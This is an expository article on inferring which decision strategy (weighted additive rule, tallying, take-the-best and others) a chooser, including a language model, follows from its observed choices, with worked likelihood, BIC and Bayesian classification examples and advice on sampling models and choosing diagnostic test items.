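# Classifying which decision strategies language models use from their observed choices

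## Decision strategies and what a choice can reveal

A decision strategy is a rule for choosing among options. It specifies which attributes (such as price) the chooser uses, how the chooser combines them, and which option then wins. Psychologists have proposed such rules for people since the 1950s and have developed methods for inferring from a person's choices which rule that person follows. With some changes, researchers can apply these methods to large language models. Which rule a model follows now matters in practice because people let models shop for them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that this kind of commerce could reach $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030.

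Suppose a user asks a model to buy one of two pairs of headphones and says that price matters most. The first pair costs $60, has a review score of 4.5 and runs for 20 hours on a charge. The second costs $90, scores 4.3 and runs for 40 hours. The model buys the first pair. Weighing all three attributes would lead to this choice if the lower price and better reviews were worth more than the extra 20 hours. Comparing only the prices would lead to the same choice, as would counting each pair's advantages, since the first has two and the second has one.

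The next purchase may distinguish these rules. Suppose the first pair costs $88, two dollars less than the second, and the second has better reviews and longer battery life. Choosing on price alone still favors the first pair. Counting advantages favors the second, and so does weighing them, unless the two-dollar saving gets an enormous weight.

Someone who knows a model's decision strategy can predict what it will choose from new options. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a simple weighted rule to language models' choices between drugs, policies and software products, and the rule predicted 80.4% of the choices held back for testing. The strategy also determines whether other advantages can outweigh the user's stated priority. "Price matters most" might mean that price should get the largest weight, or that nothing else should count unless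 prices are equal. A user who writes "safety first" about a child's car seat probably means something close to the second.

### The main strategies

The standard account of how one ought to choose is the weighted additive rule. The chooser multiplies each attribute value by a weight that expresses the attribute's importance, adds the products for each option, and takes the option with the higher sum:

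V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the option's value on the first attribute and w₁ is that attribute's weight. Goh and Stevens (2021), in *Attribute-based choice*, give the example of apartments that differ in price, location, deposit and amenities. The rule uses all of this information, which makes it laborious for a person to apply.

Equal weighting uses the same sum but gives every attribute the same weight. The size of a difference still matters, so a lead of seven points on one attribute can outweigh a lead of two points on each of three others. Tallying also ignores size. The chooser counts the attributes on which each option is better, picks the option with the higher count, and guesses if they tie. The two rules coincide when every attribute is a yes or a no, as Bröder, Newell and Platzer (2010) point out in *Cue integration vs. exemplar-based reasoning in multi-attribute decisions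 from memory*, because adding ones and zeros is the same as counting the ones.

Take-the-best bases each decision on a single attribute. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced it for questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants, and summarized it as "take the best, ignore the rest". Psychologists call the attributes cues in studies where people infer an unknown quantity. The chooser ranks the attributes by validity, meaning how reliably each one points to the right answer, and checks the top one first. If only one city has that attribute, the chooser picks that city and stops. Otherwise the chooser checks the next attribute, and guesses if none are left. In the original algorithm, a person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one without checking any attributes. This step applies when people answer from memory,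 but not when a prompt lists both options with their attributes.

Many choices are matters of taste, with no right answer. The chooser then ranks attributes by importance instead of validity, and psychologists call this strategy a lexicographic heuristic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter. A variant called the lexicographic semiorder treats very small differences as ties. A chooser who followed it would probably ignore the two-dollar saving on the headphones and compare the reviews next.

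Tallying and take-the-best both simplify the weighted additive rule. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, describe tallying as dropping the weighting and take-the-best as dropping the adding. Tallying therefore requires knowing only which direction is good on each attribute, while take-the-best also requires the attributes' order of importance, and the weighted additive rule requires their numerical weights.

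Two further strategies use thresholds, and people often apply them to long lists of options. In elimination by aspects, the chooser sets a minimum for the most important attribute, removes every option that falls short, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option remains. In Amos Tversky's original 1972 version, which Kohli and Jedidi (2015) quote, the chooser instead draws an attribute at random at each stage, with a probability proportional to its weight. In satisficing, an idea of Herbert Simon's, the chooser sets a minimum for every attribute at the outset, then considers the options one at a time and accepts the first that meets them all. The outcome of satisficing can therefore depend on the order in which the options appear.

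The weighted additive rule, equal weighting and tallying are compensatory because enough advantages on some attributes can make up for a disadvantage on another. Take-the-best, elimination by aspects and satisficing are noncompensatory. If price decides a choice under take-the-best, longer battery life cannot reverse it, and a satisficer will reject headphones with a bad review score even if they are cheap. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, illustrate the idea with the American basketball team at the 1992 Olympics. Anyone who had read the first five names on the roster could predict a win over Angola without reading the rest. Ignoring the remaining information was sensible because nothing further down either team's roster could have changed the prediction.

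Whether a rule is compensatory is separate from the order in which a chooser takes in information. Goh and Stevens distinguish considering one option at a time from comparing the options attribute by attribute. Satisficing means considering one option at a time and is noncompensatory, while a person can tally attribute by attribute and still make trade-offs. The choice seldom shows the order, so researchers look for it through process tracing, which collects data such as eye movements before the choice.

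### Two items that separate three strategies

The example here uses four yes/no attributes with validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, the same values that Hilbig and Moshagen (2014) use in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*. They define an attribute's validity as the proportion of pairs in which the option with the attribute is the better one, counting only pairs in which exactly one option has it. In Lee and Zhang's data on 83 German cities, for instance, having a university has a validity of about .7 for predicting which of two cities has the larger population.

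The weighted additive rule needs weights, and raw validities are poor ones. An attribute with a validity of .5 is no better than a coin toss and should have zero weight, but using raw validities would give it more than half the weight of the best attribute here. Lee and Zhang use the log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)), which is zero at .5. Using log-odds also justifies adding the weights. A validity of .9 means odds of 9 to 1, and when attributes are independent pieces of evidence, their odds multiply, so their log-odds add. The weights for the four attributes are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41.

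In both items below, option A has only attribute 1. Option B has attributes 2, 3 and 4 in item 1, but only attributes 3 and 4 in item 2.

| | Weight | Item 1, A | Item 1, B | Item 2, A | Item 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 2.20 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attribute 2 | 1.39 | no | yes | no | no |
| Attribute 3 | 0.85 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Attribute 4 | 0.41 | no | yes | no | yes |
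| Weighted sum (before rounding) | | 2.20 | 2.64 | 2.20 | 1.25 |
| Count | | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Take-the-best stops at attribute 1 and gives A for both items, while tallying gives B for both. The weighted additive rule gives B for item 1, where the three lesser attributes together outweigh attribute 1, and A for item 2, where the remaining two do not. The odds favor B by 14 to 9 in item 1, which is fairly close, and A by 9 to 3.5 in item 2.

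The fourth possible pattern, A and then B, fits none of the three. It would be odd under any sensible rule, because item 2 is the same as item 1 except that B loses an advantage, which gives a chooser who preferred A more reason to choose it again. A single such pair of answers could be a slip, so researchers collect many answers and score each strategy by how probable it makes the full set of choices.

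Under Tversky's elimination by aspects, the choice on either item can vary from one trial to the next. If the chooser draws attributes with probability proportional to the four weights, skipping any that neither option has, it picks A about 45% of the time on item 1 and about 64% of the time on item 2. A single attribute decides each choice, and the other attributes cannot compensate for it, but over many trials the chooser still picks the option with the higher weighted sum more often.

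The weighted additive rule's answers depend on how its weights are set. Hilbig and Moshagen's version uses raw validities. In item 2 it would compare .9 with .7 + .6 and give B, so this pair of items could not distinguish it from tallying. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, first subtract .5 from each validity. The resulting weights of .4, .3, .2 and .1 give the same answers as the log-odds, B for item 1 and A for item 2. According to Jekel and Glöckner (2016), in *How to Identify Strategy Use and Adaptive Strategy Selection*, studies that omitted this correction overestimated how often people rely on simple heuristics.

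Steeper weights instead push the weighted additive rule toward take-the-best. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes theories of human choice and tests them on volunteers. One of its theories raises each validity to a power that differs from person to person. A power near 0 makes all the weights nearly equal, as in tallying. A power of 1 leaves the weighted additive rule unchanged, and a large power lets the top attribute dominate, as in take-the-best. Squaring the weights in the table also makes the top attribute dominate. The squares are 4.83, 1.92, 0.72 and 0.16, and the first exceeds the other three combined. The rule is still compensatory in form, but the other attributes can never outweigh the first, so a chooser who adds up squared weights answers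 A both times.

### Strategy and preference

A chooser's preferences are which attributes matter to them and how much, while their strategy is how they use those attributes to decide. Two shoppers may both choose based on the first attribute on which the products differ, but often disagree because one starts with price and the other with safety. Shoppers who rank the attributes identically can also disagree if one decides at the first difference and the other adds up the values of all the attributes.

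Lee and Newell (2011), in *Using hierarchical Bayesian methods to examine the tools of decision-making*, used simulations to study search order and stopping rules separately. They created 20 artificial subjects, each of whom judged which city was larger in 100 pairs of German cities. In one simulation, all the subjects decided by a single cue but searched the cues in different orders, and the statistical model recovered those orders well from the choices alone. In another, all the subjects used the same order, but some stopped early and others kept searching. The choices were enough to classify subjects as behaving like take-the-best or like the weighted additive rule. The first analysis assumed that the stopping rule was known and the second that the search order was known, but both may be unknown for a language model.

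In the two items, take-the-best can give the same answers as another strategy, depending on how the model ranks the attributes. Suppose a model follows take-the-best but ranks attribute 2 above attribute 1. It picks B in item 1 because only B has attribute 2. In item 2 neither option has attribute 2, so attribute 1 decides and the model picks A. The weighted additive rule gives the same two answers. If the model ranks attribute 3 first instead, take-the-best picks B both times, as tallying does. The two items can therefore identify a strategy only if the researcher establishes the ranking independently, either by stating the validities in the prompt and checking that the model uses them, or by estimating the ranking from other choices.

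### How a language model produces a choice

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often adjust. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

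Suppose a model must answer with a single letter, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are .7 for A and .3 for B. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's probability to about .84, and raising it to 2 lowers it to about .60. Near zero, the model answers A every time, and it would do so even if the original probabilities were .51 and .49. Perfect consistency at a low temperature therefore does not show a firm preference. A single answer is also weak evidence about the underlying probabilities, so researchers read them directly where the provider reveals them, or else sample the same prompt repeatedly. Freedman and Toni sampled each prompt three times.

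Models of human choice often use the same formula to represent randomness in the chooser. The version of tallying in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) applies a softmax to the two counts, so that the answer becomes more reliable as the gap between them grows, and adds a small chance of a blind guess. This randomness is part of a hypothesis about the chooser, whereas the sampling temperature is a software setting that can make a language model look more or less erratic without changing the network.

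Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, a text known as a chain of thought. Every token of it becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the probabilities at the final letter depend on what the model has just written. If the reasoning ends by declaring A the safer product, the letter A is nearly certain, even though a fresh run might have reasoned its way to B. The overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the chains c that the model might write:

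P(A) = Σ P(c) × P(A given c)

When a model reasons before answering, most of the randomness is in the reasoning rather than the final letter. A researcher therefore has to run the model from the start many times to estimate how often it picks A.

Freedman and Toni tested four families of models with and without reasoning. They changed the reasoning effort setting for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and switched a thinking mode on or off for Qwen3-14B. For Ministral-3-14B, they had to use two versions of the model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. If these two versions choose differently, the cause may be the written reasoning or other differences between the two networks.

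## Scoring candidate strategies against a record of choices

A record of choices rarely matches any strategy perfectly, so researchers need a way to score imperfect matches. The obvious score is the number of choices that each strategy predicts correctly. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026) looked only at items on which the weighted additive rule and take-the-best disagree, and assigned each participant to the rule that matched more of their choices. It assigned about 69% of participants to the weighted additive rule when the options had three or four attributes, and 63% when they had five. *The role of inhibition in modeling decision making with spiking neural networks* (2026) applied the same count to networks of simulated neurons. In one condition, it classified 22 of 24 networks of each design as using the weighted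 additive rule.

Counting matches works fairly well here because there are only two candidate strategies and they always predict opposite answers, so a more elaborate method would pick the same one. But a participant who flipped a coin on every item would also get a label, and 11 matches out of 20 would give the same label as 20 out of 20.

### Strategies that sometimes guess

Counting has a worse problem when a strategy makes no prediction on some items. The table shows three types of item that Bröder and Schiffer devised, with the same four yes/no attributes as before.

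| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of option A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attributes of option B | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Weighted additive rule | A | B | A |
| Tallying | A | B | guess |
| Take-the-best | A | A | A |

Suppose a chooser tallies, slips 10% of the time, and answers 30 items of each type. On types 1 and 2, where both strategies predict the same answer, it gives that answer 27 times each. On type 3, the weighted additive rule predicts A, but the counts tie, so the chooser guesses and picks A 16 times. The weighted additive rule scores 27 + 27 + 16 = 70 matches, while tallying scores 69 if the researcher credits it with half of the 30 guesses. The researcher therefore mislabels the chooser as weighted additive. This error occurs whenever the chooser picks A in more than 15 of its 30 guesses, which happens about 43% of the time.

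Leaving out the items on which a strategy guesses does not help. A chooser who follows the weighted additive rule but slips on 10% of choices would then match both strategies about 90% of the time, so the label would again depend on chance. The count leaves out the most informative fact about type 3, that tallying predicts an even split between A and B while the weighted additive rule predicts a strong majority for A.

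A high overall match rate can also hide a pattern in the mismatches. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, give the example of choosing whichever city one has heard of. People's choices often agree with this rule more than 80% of the time. But people tend to follow it when it gives the right answer and depart from it when it gives the wrong one. If the mismatches were only slips, they would be about equally common in both cases, so people must be using some other knowledge.

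*Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (Bröder, 2002) tested an informal procedure for comparing strategies, taken from a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, on simulated data where the right answer was known. The procedure lacked formal criteria for estimating the strategies' parameters, and its conclusions were invalid.

### Bröder and Schiffer's method

In *Bayesian strategy assessment in multi-attribute decision making*, Bröder and Schiffer (2003) proposed calculating how probable each strategy makes the whole record of choices. The researcher first groups the items into types and writes down whether each strategy predicts A, B or a guess for each type.

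The method then assumes that a chooser following a strategy gives the unpredicted answer with the same probability ε, the execution error, on every item type for which the strategy makes a prediction. Where the strategy guesses, each answer has probability .5. Holding the error constant makes a strategy testable. If each item type could have its own error rate, any strategy could reproduce any record, and the error rates would only measure how often the choices differed from the strategy's predictions.

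Suppose the chooser answers nⱼ items of type j and gives the predicted answer mⱼ times. If the answers are independent, each item type follows a binomial distribution, and the likelihood of the full record is the product over item types:

L = Πⱼ C(nⱼ, mⱼ) × (1 − ε)^mⱼ × ε^(nⱼ − mⱼ)

C(nⱼ, mⱼ) is the number of orders in which the matches and mismatches could have occurred. For an item type on which the strategy guesses, both (1 − ε) and ε become .5.

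The researcher does not know ε in advance and estimates it as the value that makes the record most probable. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, give the formula, which amounts to leaving out the items on which the strategy guesses and dividing the number of unpredicted answers by the number of remaining answers. For the tallying chooser above, the estimated error is 6/60 = .10 under tallying and 20/90 = .22 under the weighted additive rule. The likelihood is about 1,600 times higher under tallying, even though the weighted additive rule has one more match.

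A strategy with an adjustable error rate has an advantage over one without, because it can adapt to the data. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for this:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of answers. Lower values are better. If the researcher fixes the attribute weights beforehand, take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule each have one free parameter, the execution error. Pure guessing has none. It belongs in every comparison because a strategy that predicts the choices no better than guessing does not explain them.

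Researchers also set an upper limit on the execution error. The highest sensible limit is .5, because above that the chooser usually does the opposite of what the strategy predicts. Many researchers are stricter. Moshagen and Hilbig drop a strategy at .30, and Davis-Stober and Brown allow at most .20 in one version of their analysis and .03 in another. With 40 answers, a chooser that flips a coin would have an error of .40 or less for any given strategy about 13% of the time, but .30 or less in less than 1% of cases.

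A limit on a strategy's error rate matters more for language models than for people because it is easier to collect many answers from a model. With 40 answers, BIC favors guessing over a strategy with an error rate of .35 or higher, but with 1,000 answers it favors even a strategy with an error rate of .45. Such a result shows that the answers are not random, but the strategy still gets nearly half of them wrong, so calling it the model's strategy would be misleading.

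Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, used the method in an experiment with 67 students. The students memorized what ten suspects in an invented murder case had worn, then judged from memory which of two suspects was the likelier killer. Platzer and Bröder counted a student as guessing if even the best-fitting strategy had an error of .40 or more, and left the student unclassified if two strategies tied. Among students who had learned the clothes from pictures, 12 of 17 were classified as using take-the-best when the most informative garment was also the most eye-catching, compared with 5 of 17 when the order was reversed.

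### The two-item example

Suppose a researcher samples a language model 20 times on each of the two items from the previous section, and the model answers A 14 times on item 1 and 17 times on item 2.

Take-the-best predicts A on both items, so the 6 B answers on item 1 and the 3 on item 2 count as errors. Its estimated error is 9/40 = .225. The weighted additive rule predicts B on item 1 and A on item 2, which makes 14 + 3 = 17 errors, or .425. The binomial coefficients are the same for every strategy and cancel in any comparison, so the log-likelihoods below leave them out. For take-the-best:

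ln(L) = 31 ln(.775) + 9 ln(.225) ≈ −21.3

The penalty for one free parameter is ln(40), or about 3.7.

| Strategy | Prediction | Error | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A, A | .225 | −21.3 | 46.3 |
| Guessing | none | .5 | −27.7 | 55.5 |
| Weighted additive rule | B, A | .425 | −27.3 | 58.2 |
| Tallying | B, B | .5 (limit) | −27.7 | 59.1 |

Without a limit on the error, tallying would have the same log-likelihood as take-the-best, −21.3. Tallying predicts the opposite of take-the-best on both items, so its error would be .775. It would then be impossible to distinguish a model that follows take-the-best fairly well from one that follows tallying very badly.

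A difference in BIC converts into an approximate Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the record is under one strategy than under another after allowing for the free parameters:

Bayes factor ≈ exp((BIC of the rival − BIC of the winner)/2)

The evidence favors take-the-best over guessing by a factor of about 95, and over the weighted additive rule by a factor of about 380. Both are far above 3, the threshold Moshagen and Hilbig use for positive evidence. The weighted additive rule does worse than guessing because its small gain in likelihood is less than the penalty for its free parameter.

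Of these four strategies, and assuming a constant execution error, take-the-best accounts for the answers best. This does not show that the model checks attribute 1 and stops, because a weighted additive rule with steeper weights also predicts A on both items and would get exactly the same score. The factor of 95 also comes from only two prompts. Another 20 samples of item 1 would give a better estimate of how the model answers that item, but would not show whether it behaves the same way when the options differ on other attributes.

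### When the right strategy is not on the list

A Bayes factor compares the candidates with each other, so one of them will usually score highest even if all of them are wrong. To measure how much this matters, Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 choosers for each of several strategies, with 30 answers to each of the three item types in the earlier table and a 10% execution error. When the true strategy was among the candidates, the method correctly classified 99.6% of the choosers who followed the weighted additive rule, 97.9% of those who tallied and all of those who followed take-the-best. It also left 99.9% of the random choosers unclassified.

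They then simulated 1,000 choosers who used a strategy that was not on the list. These choosers compared the options attribute by attribute and took the first to reach three positive values. This strategy predicts A on types 1 and 3 but a guess on type 2, where neither option has three positive values. The method still classified about 85% of these choosers, roughly half as weighted additive and half as take-the-best. These two strategies disagree only on type 2, so the guesses there determined which label a chooser received. Over 99% of the data sets had a Bayes factor above 3 between the best and second-best strategies, so the Bayes factors alone would not have revealed the error.

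Moshagen and Hilbig's remedy is to test whether each strategy fits the data at all before comparing it with its rivals. The test uses the statistic G², which compares observed counts with the counts that a strategy leads one to expect:

G² = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed/expected)

In the two-item example, take-the-best with an error of .225 implies 15.5 A answers on each item. The model gave 14 and 17, so G² is 1.3, well below 3.84, the threshold for rejecting the strategy at the 5% level. For the weighted additive rule, G² is 13.2, so the test clearly rejects it. In the simulations, the test rejected every candidate for 95.5% of the choosers who used the unlisted strategy. But it also left 6% to 10% of the other choosers unclassified, although their true strategy was on the list.

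A strategy can pass this test even if it did not produce the choices. Moshagen and Hilbig cite Peter Wason's experiments, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 8 and try to work out the rule behind them. Doubling fits, but the rule may be that any three numbers are allowed. Take-the-best passes with only two items partly because there are few chances for a mismatch.

### Errors that depend on the item

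A constant execution error is a reasonable assumption for a chooser who works out the right answer and then occasionally presses the wrong button. It is a poor assumption for the weighted additive rule if close decisions are harder than clear-cut ones. *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* (Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, 2017) used one item type where the log-odds favored an option by 2.23 and another where the margin was only 0.04. A constant error implies that a chooser following the rule is equally reliable on both.

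A constant error rate is even less plausible for language models, because their answer probabilities vary with the prompt. A model that adds up evidence might choose A with probability .95 on an easy item and .55 on a close one.

Hilbig and Moshagen showed in their 2014 paper how badly Bröder and Schiffer's method handles such a chooser. They simulated 1,000 data sets in which the probability of choosing A depended on δ, A's lead in the weighted sum:

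p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−4δ))

On the three item types, δ was .50, −.10 and .30, which gives probabilities of .88, .40 and .77. (These values of δ follow from subtracting .5 from each validity, although the paper describes the weights as validities.) Bröder and Schiffer's method correctly classified fewer than 30% of the data sets as weighted additive, left 67% unclassified, and assigned the remaining 3.5% to tallying or take-the-best. When the simulated choosers had a constant error of 10%, it correctly classified 99%.

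Hilbig and Moshagen's generalization lets the error differ between item types but fixes the order. A chooser who adds up weighted evidence should err least where the lead is largest, so for the three item types:

e₁ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ .5

Any curve that rises with the lead satisfies the order constraint, whereas fixing the error rates at the formula's values would fail a chooser who used the same strategy but had a steeper or shallower curve. The method estimates e₃ as a fraction of e₂, and e₁ as a fraction of e₃. If a chooser picks A on 80, 40 and 70 of 100 items of each type, then e₂ is .40, e₃ is three quarters of that, or .30, and e₁ is two thirds of .30, or .20. A chooser who made more errors on type 3 than on type 2 would need a fraction above 1, which the method does not allow, so the strategy would fit poorly.

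The same framework can score both strategies with a constant error rate and strategies that predict exact probabilities. Tversky's version of elimination by aspects has no free parameters and predicts a 45% chance of A on the first item and 64% on the second. Its log-likelihood for the 14 and 17 A answers is −25.4, so its BIC is 50.8, which is better than guessing but worse than take-the-best.

Most of take-the-best's lead over the weighted additive rule on the two items came from assuming a constant error rate. The weighted additive rule favors B on item 1 by about 0.4 and A on item 2 by about 0.9, so a model using it should err more often on item 1. If the error rate can differ between items, the best values within the constraints are .5 on item 1 and .15 on item 2. The rule's log-likelihood then rises from −27.3 to −22.3, only one unit below take-the-best's. At the best-fitting error rates,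 the record is only 2.7 times more probable under take-the-best than under the weighted additive rule, before any penalty for the latter's extra flexibility.

BIC cannot properly penalize a model's flexibility because it only counts parameters. A rule with three ordered error rates would receive the same penalty as a model with three unrestricted ones, although the rule can fit far fewer records. Davis-Stober and Brown make the same point about their two limits on the execution error. A strategy allowed error rates up to .20 can fit many more records than one allowed rates up to .03, but both have one parameter.

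Both pairs of researchers instead use criteria based on minimum description length, which measure a model's flexibility by how many records it could have fitted. Davis-Stober and Brown's version, normalized maximum likelihood, divides a model's highest likelihood for the actual record by the sum of its highest likelihoods for all possible records. Two items with 20 samples each have 21 × 21 = 441 possible records. Larger experiments have too many to list, so Davis-Stober and Brown estimated the sum from 10,000 random records. In a test on 25 simulated choosers, BIC and normalized maximum likelihood selected the same model 76% of the time, and the disagreements involved mixtures of strategies.

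With a description-length criterion and 30 answers per item type, Hilbig and Moshagen's method correctly classified 97.4% of simulated choosers overall. It correctly classified 99.2% of those using the probabilistic weighted additive rule, 99.7% using take-the-best, 97.4% using tallying and 93.2% of those guessing. Their approximation to the criterion needed at least 27 answers per item type in this design. Distinguishing the probabilistic weighted additive rule from its constant-error version required more data, with success rates of 85% at 30 answers per item type, 92% at 50 and 96% at 100.

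The usual test of absolute fit does not work with order constraints, so Hilbig and Moshagen add a baseline model to the list of candidates. This model gives each item type its own unrestricted error rate, so it can fit any record, but it receives the largest penalty for flexibility. If it scores best, none of the named strategies is adequate. They tested this on simulated choosers who tallied but ignored attribute 1. Without the baseline, the method mislabeled all of them, 93% as ordinary tallying and 7% as guessing. Adding the baseline left 99.9% unclassified.

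The generalization also made a large difference with real people. Hilbig and Moshagen asked 79 participants to judge which of two fictitious products was better, using four expert ratings of known validity. Bröder and Schiffer's method left more than a third of them unclassified. The generalized method left only three unclassified and assigned 87% of participants to one of the two versions of the weighted additive rule.

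Heck and colleagues obtained a similar result with 104 participants and 40 trials per item type. They also tested a probabilistic take-the-best, in which errors become more likely as the chooser has to check more attributes. Under both of the statistical criteria they used, they classified 78% of participants in the weighted additive family and 9% in the take-the-best family. However, the type of error they inferred depended on the criterion. Under one, they assigned 46% of participants to the weighted additive rule with a constant error and 32% to its probabilistic version. Under the other, these percentages were reversed.

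### Regression weights

An older approach estimates the attribute weights from the choices and reads the strategy off their pattern. Bröder developed a method of this kind in *Take The Best, Dawes' rule, and compensatory decision strategies* (2002). Dawes' rule is another name for tallying. For choices between two options, a researcher can use a logistic regression:

log-odds of answering A = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

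Here dᵢ is 1 if only option A has attribute i, −1 if only option B has it, and 0 if both or neither has it. Roughly equal weights suggest tallying. If each weight is larger than the sum of all smaller weights, the choices look like take-the-best. Other patterns suggest a compensatory rule with unequal weights.

In the two-item example, 14 A answers out of 20 give log-odds of 0.85 on item 1, and 17 out of 20 give 1.73 on item 2. The items differ only in whether option B has attribute 2, so the weight of attribute 2 is the difference, about 0.89. The log-odds on item 1 equal b₁ − b₂ − b₃ − b₄. They are positive, so attribute 1 outweighs the other three combined, as expected under take-the-best. Strict take-the-best also requires attribute 2 to have no effect when attribute 1 already decides, so the estimated weight of 0.89 counts against the strategy. But with only 20 samples per item, the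 standard error of that weight is about 0.8, so the apparent effect could easily be chance.

Regression does not require a complete list of candidate strategies, and it shows which attributes influence the choices. However, it needs a larger and more varied set of items, because two items cannot separate the weights of attributes 1, 3 and 4. It also fails when some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, which can easily happen with a language model at a temperature near zero. Doubling those weights then always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit.

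### Bayesian latent-class models

Bayesian latent-class models treat the strategy as an unobserved category and calculate the probability that a chooser belongs to each one:

P(strategy | choices) = P(strategy) × P(choices | strategy) / Σ P(s) × P(choices | s)

The sum runs over all candidate strategies s. To obtain P(choices | strategy), the researcher averages the likelihood over all plausible execution errors instead of using only the best-fitting one. This average automatically penalizes flexibility, because a strategy that can fit many records spreads its probability among them.

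In the two-item example, if the four strategies in the table are equally probable beforehand and any constant error from 0 to .5 is equally plausible, take-the-best has a posterior probability of 99.2%. Guessing has 0.5%, the weighted additive rule 0.25% and tallying almost zero. The Bayes factor for take-the-best is about 196 over guessing, twice the BIC approximation, and about 390 over the weighted additive rule with a constant error. This second factor falls to about 11 if the errors may differ as Hilbig and Moshagen allow and all permitted combinations are equally plausible.

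These probabilities add up to 100% across the listed strategies, so an unlisted strategy gets none, however well it would have fitted. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, avoided a fixed list by inferring both the number of decision rules in a population and what those rules were. Their procedure sorted people playing a difficult game for money into three types, including "Near Rational" and "Fatalist". Other Bayesian models allow a person to switch strategies. Hough, Gluck and Lee, in *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, describe models that use several behavioral measures to infer when someone switches.

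*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026) extended latent-class classification to subjective choices. Participants made 30 choices between pairs of immigrants, 30 between pairs of Senate candidates and 30 between pairs of climate policies. The choices had no correct answers and the attributes had no stated validities, so the model had to estimate which version of each attribute a person preferred and how much weight they gave it, as well as their strategy.

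Take-the-best was the most common classification, accounting for 53.7% of participants when the two options differed on every attribute and 44.6% when they could match on some. The weighted additive rule accounted for 29.8% and 39.9%, respectively. For most participants, the most probable strategy was not the same in all three domains, so a label from one domain may not predict the strategy used in another.

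Banavar and Bansak also ran their model on simulated choosers. It recovered take-the-best and tallying well. It usually recognized the weighted additive rule when lesser attributes could outweigh the most important one, but it usually reported take-the-best when they could not, and tallying when the weights were equal. It also classified most of the choosers who flipped a coin as tallying. One reason may be that it infers which version of each attribute a person prefers, which gives tallying many ways to match random answers. Anyone who uses such a classifier on a language model should therefore test it on coin flips first, because a language model classified as tallying could be answering at random.

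## Choosing test items and sampling a language model

Most everyday choices reveal little about a chooser's strategy because the common strategies lead to the same choice. An option that is better on one attribute tends to be better on others. A laptop with a faster processor, for example, usually has more memory and a sharper screen too, so someone who picks it may have weighed every attribute, counted the advantages or looked only at the processor.

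Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured how common such agreement is in 51 datasets from fields such as biology, business and sports. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Cumulative dominance is a weaker relation, in which one option's running total never falls below the other's as the attributes are added from most to least important. Suppose one option has attributes 1 and 3 and the other has only attribute 2. The first option's running lead is 1, then 0, then 1, so it wins under take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum that ranks the attributes in this order. When Şimşek reduced the attributes to yes or no, an average of 51% of pairs showed dominance or complete equality, and 87% showed at least cumulative dominance. In those pairs the three rules can differ only when tallying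 produces a tie.

A careless choice of items can therefore make a weak theory look strong. Jekel and colleagues cite the priority heuristic, a noncompensatory rule for choosing between gambles. In the study that introduced it, the heuristic predicted the same choice as an established rival, cumulative prospect theory, on 89% of the items. Its performance dropped sharply when other researchers added items for which the two theories made different predictions.

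### Diagnostic task selection

Jekel and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for finding diagnostic items, which starts by listing every possible item. Four yes/no attributes allow 240 ordered pairs of different options. Ignoring which option comes first halves this number, and treating "both have it" the same as "neither has it" leaves 40.

Next, the researcher writes down what each strategy predicts for each item and calculates how far apart the predictions are. For strategies k and o, the distance is

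d = √Σₚ (wₚ(xₖₚ − xₒₚ))²

Here p indexes the kinds of data the study will collect, such as choices, decision times and confidence ratings, xₖₚ is strategy k's prediction, and wₚ is an optional weight. With choices alone, the distance is 1 if the two strategies predict opposite answers, .5 if one of them guesses, and 0 if they agree. The researcher rescales the distances for each pair of strategies to run from 0 to 1, averages each item's distances over all pairs, and keeps the items with the highest averages. Finally, the researcher makes sure that every pair of strategies has at least one item that separates it well.

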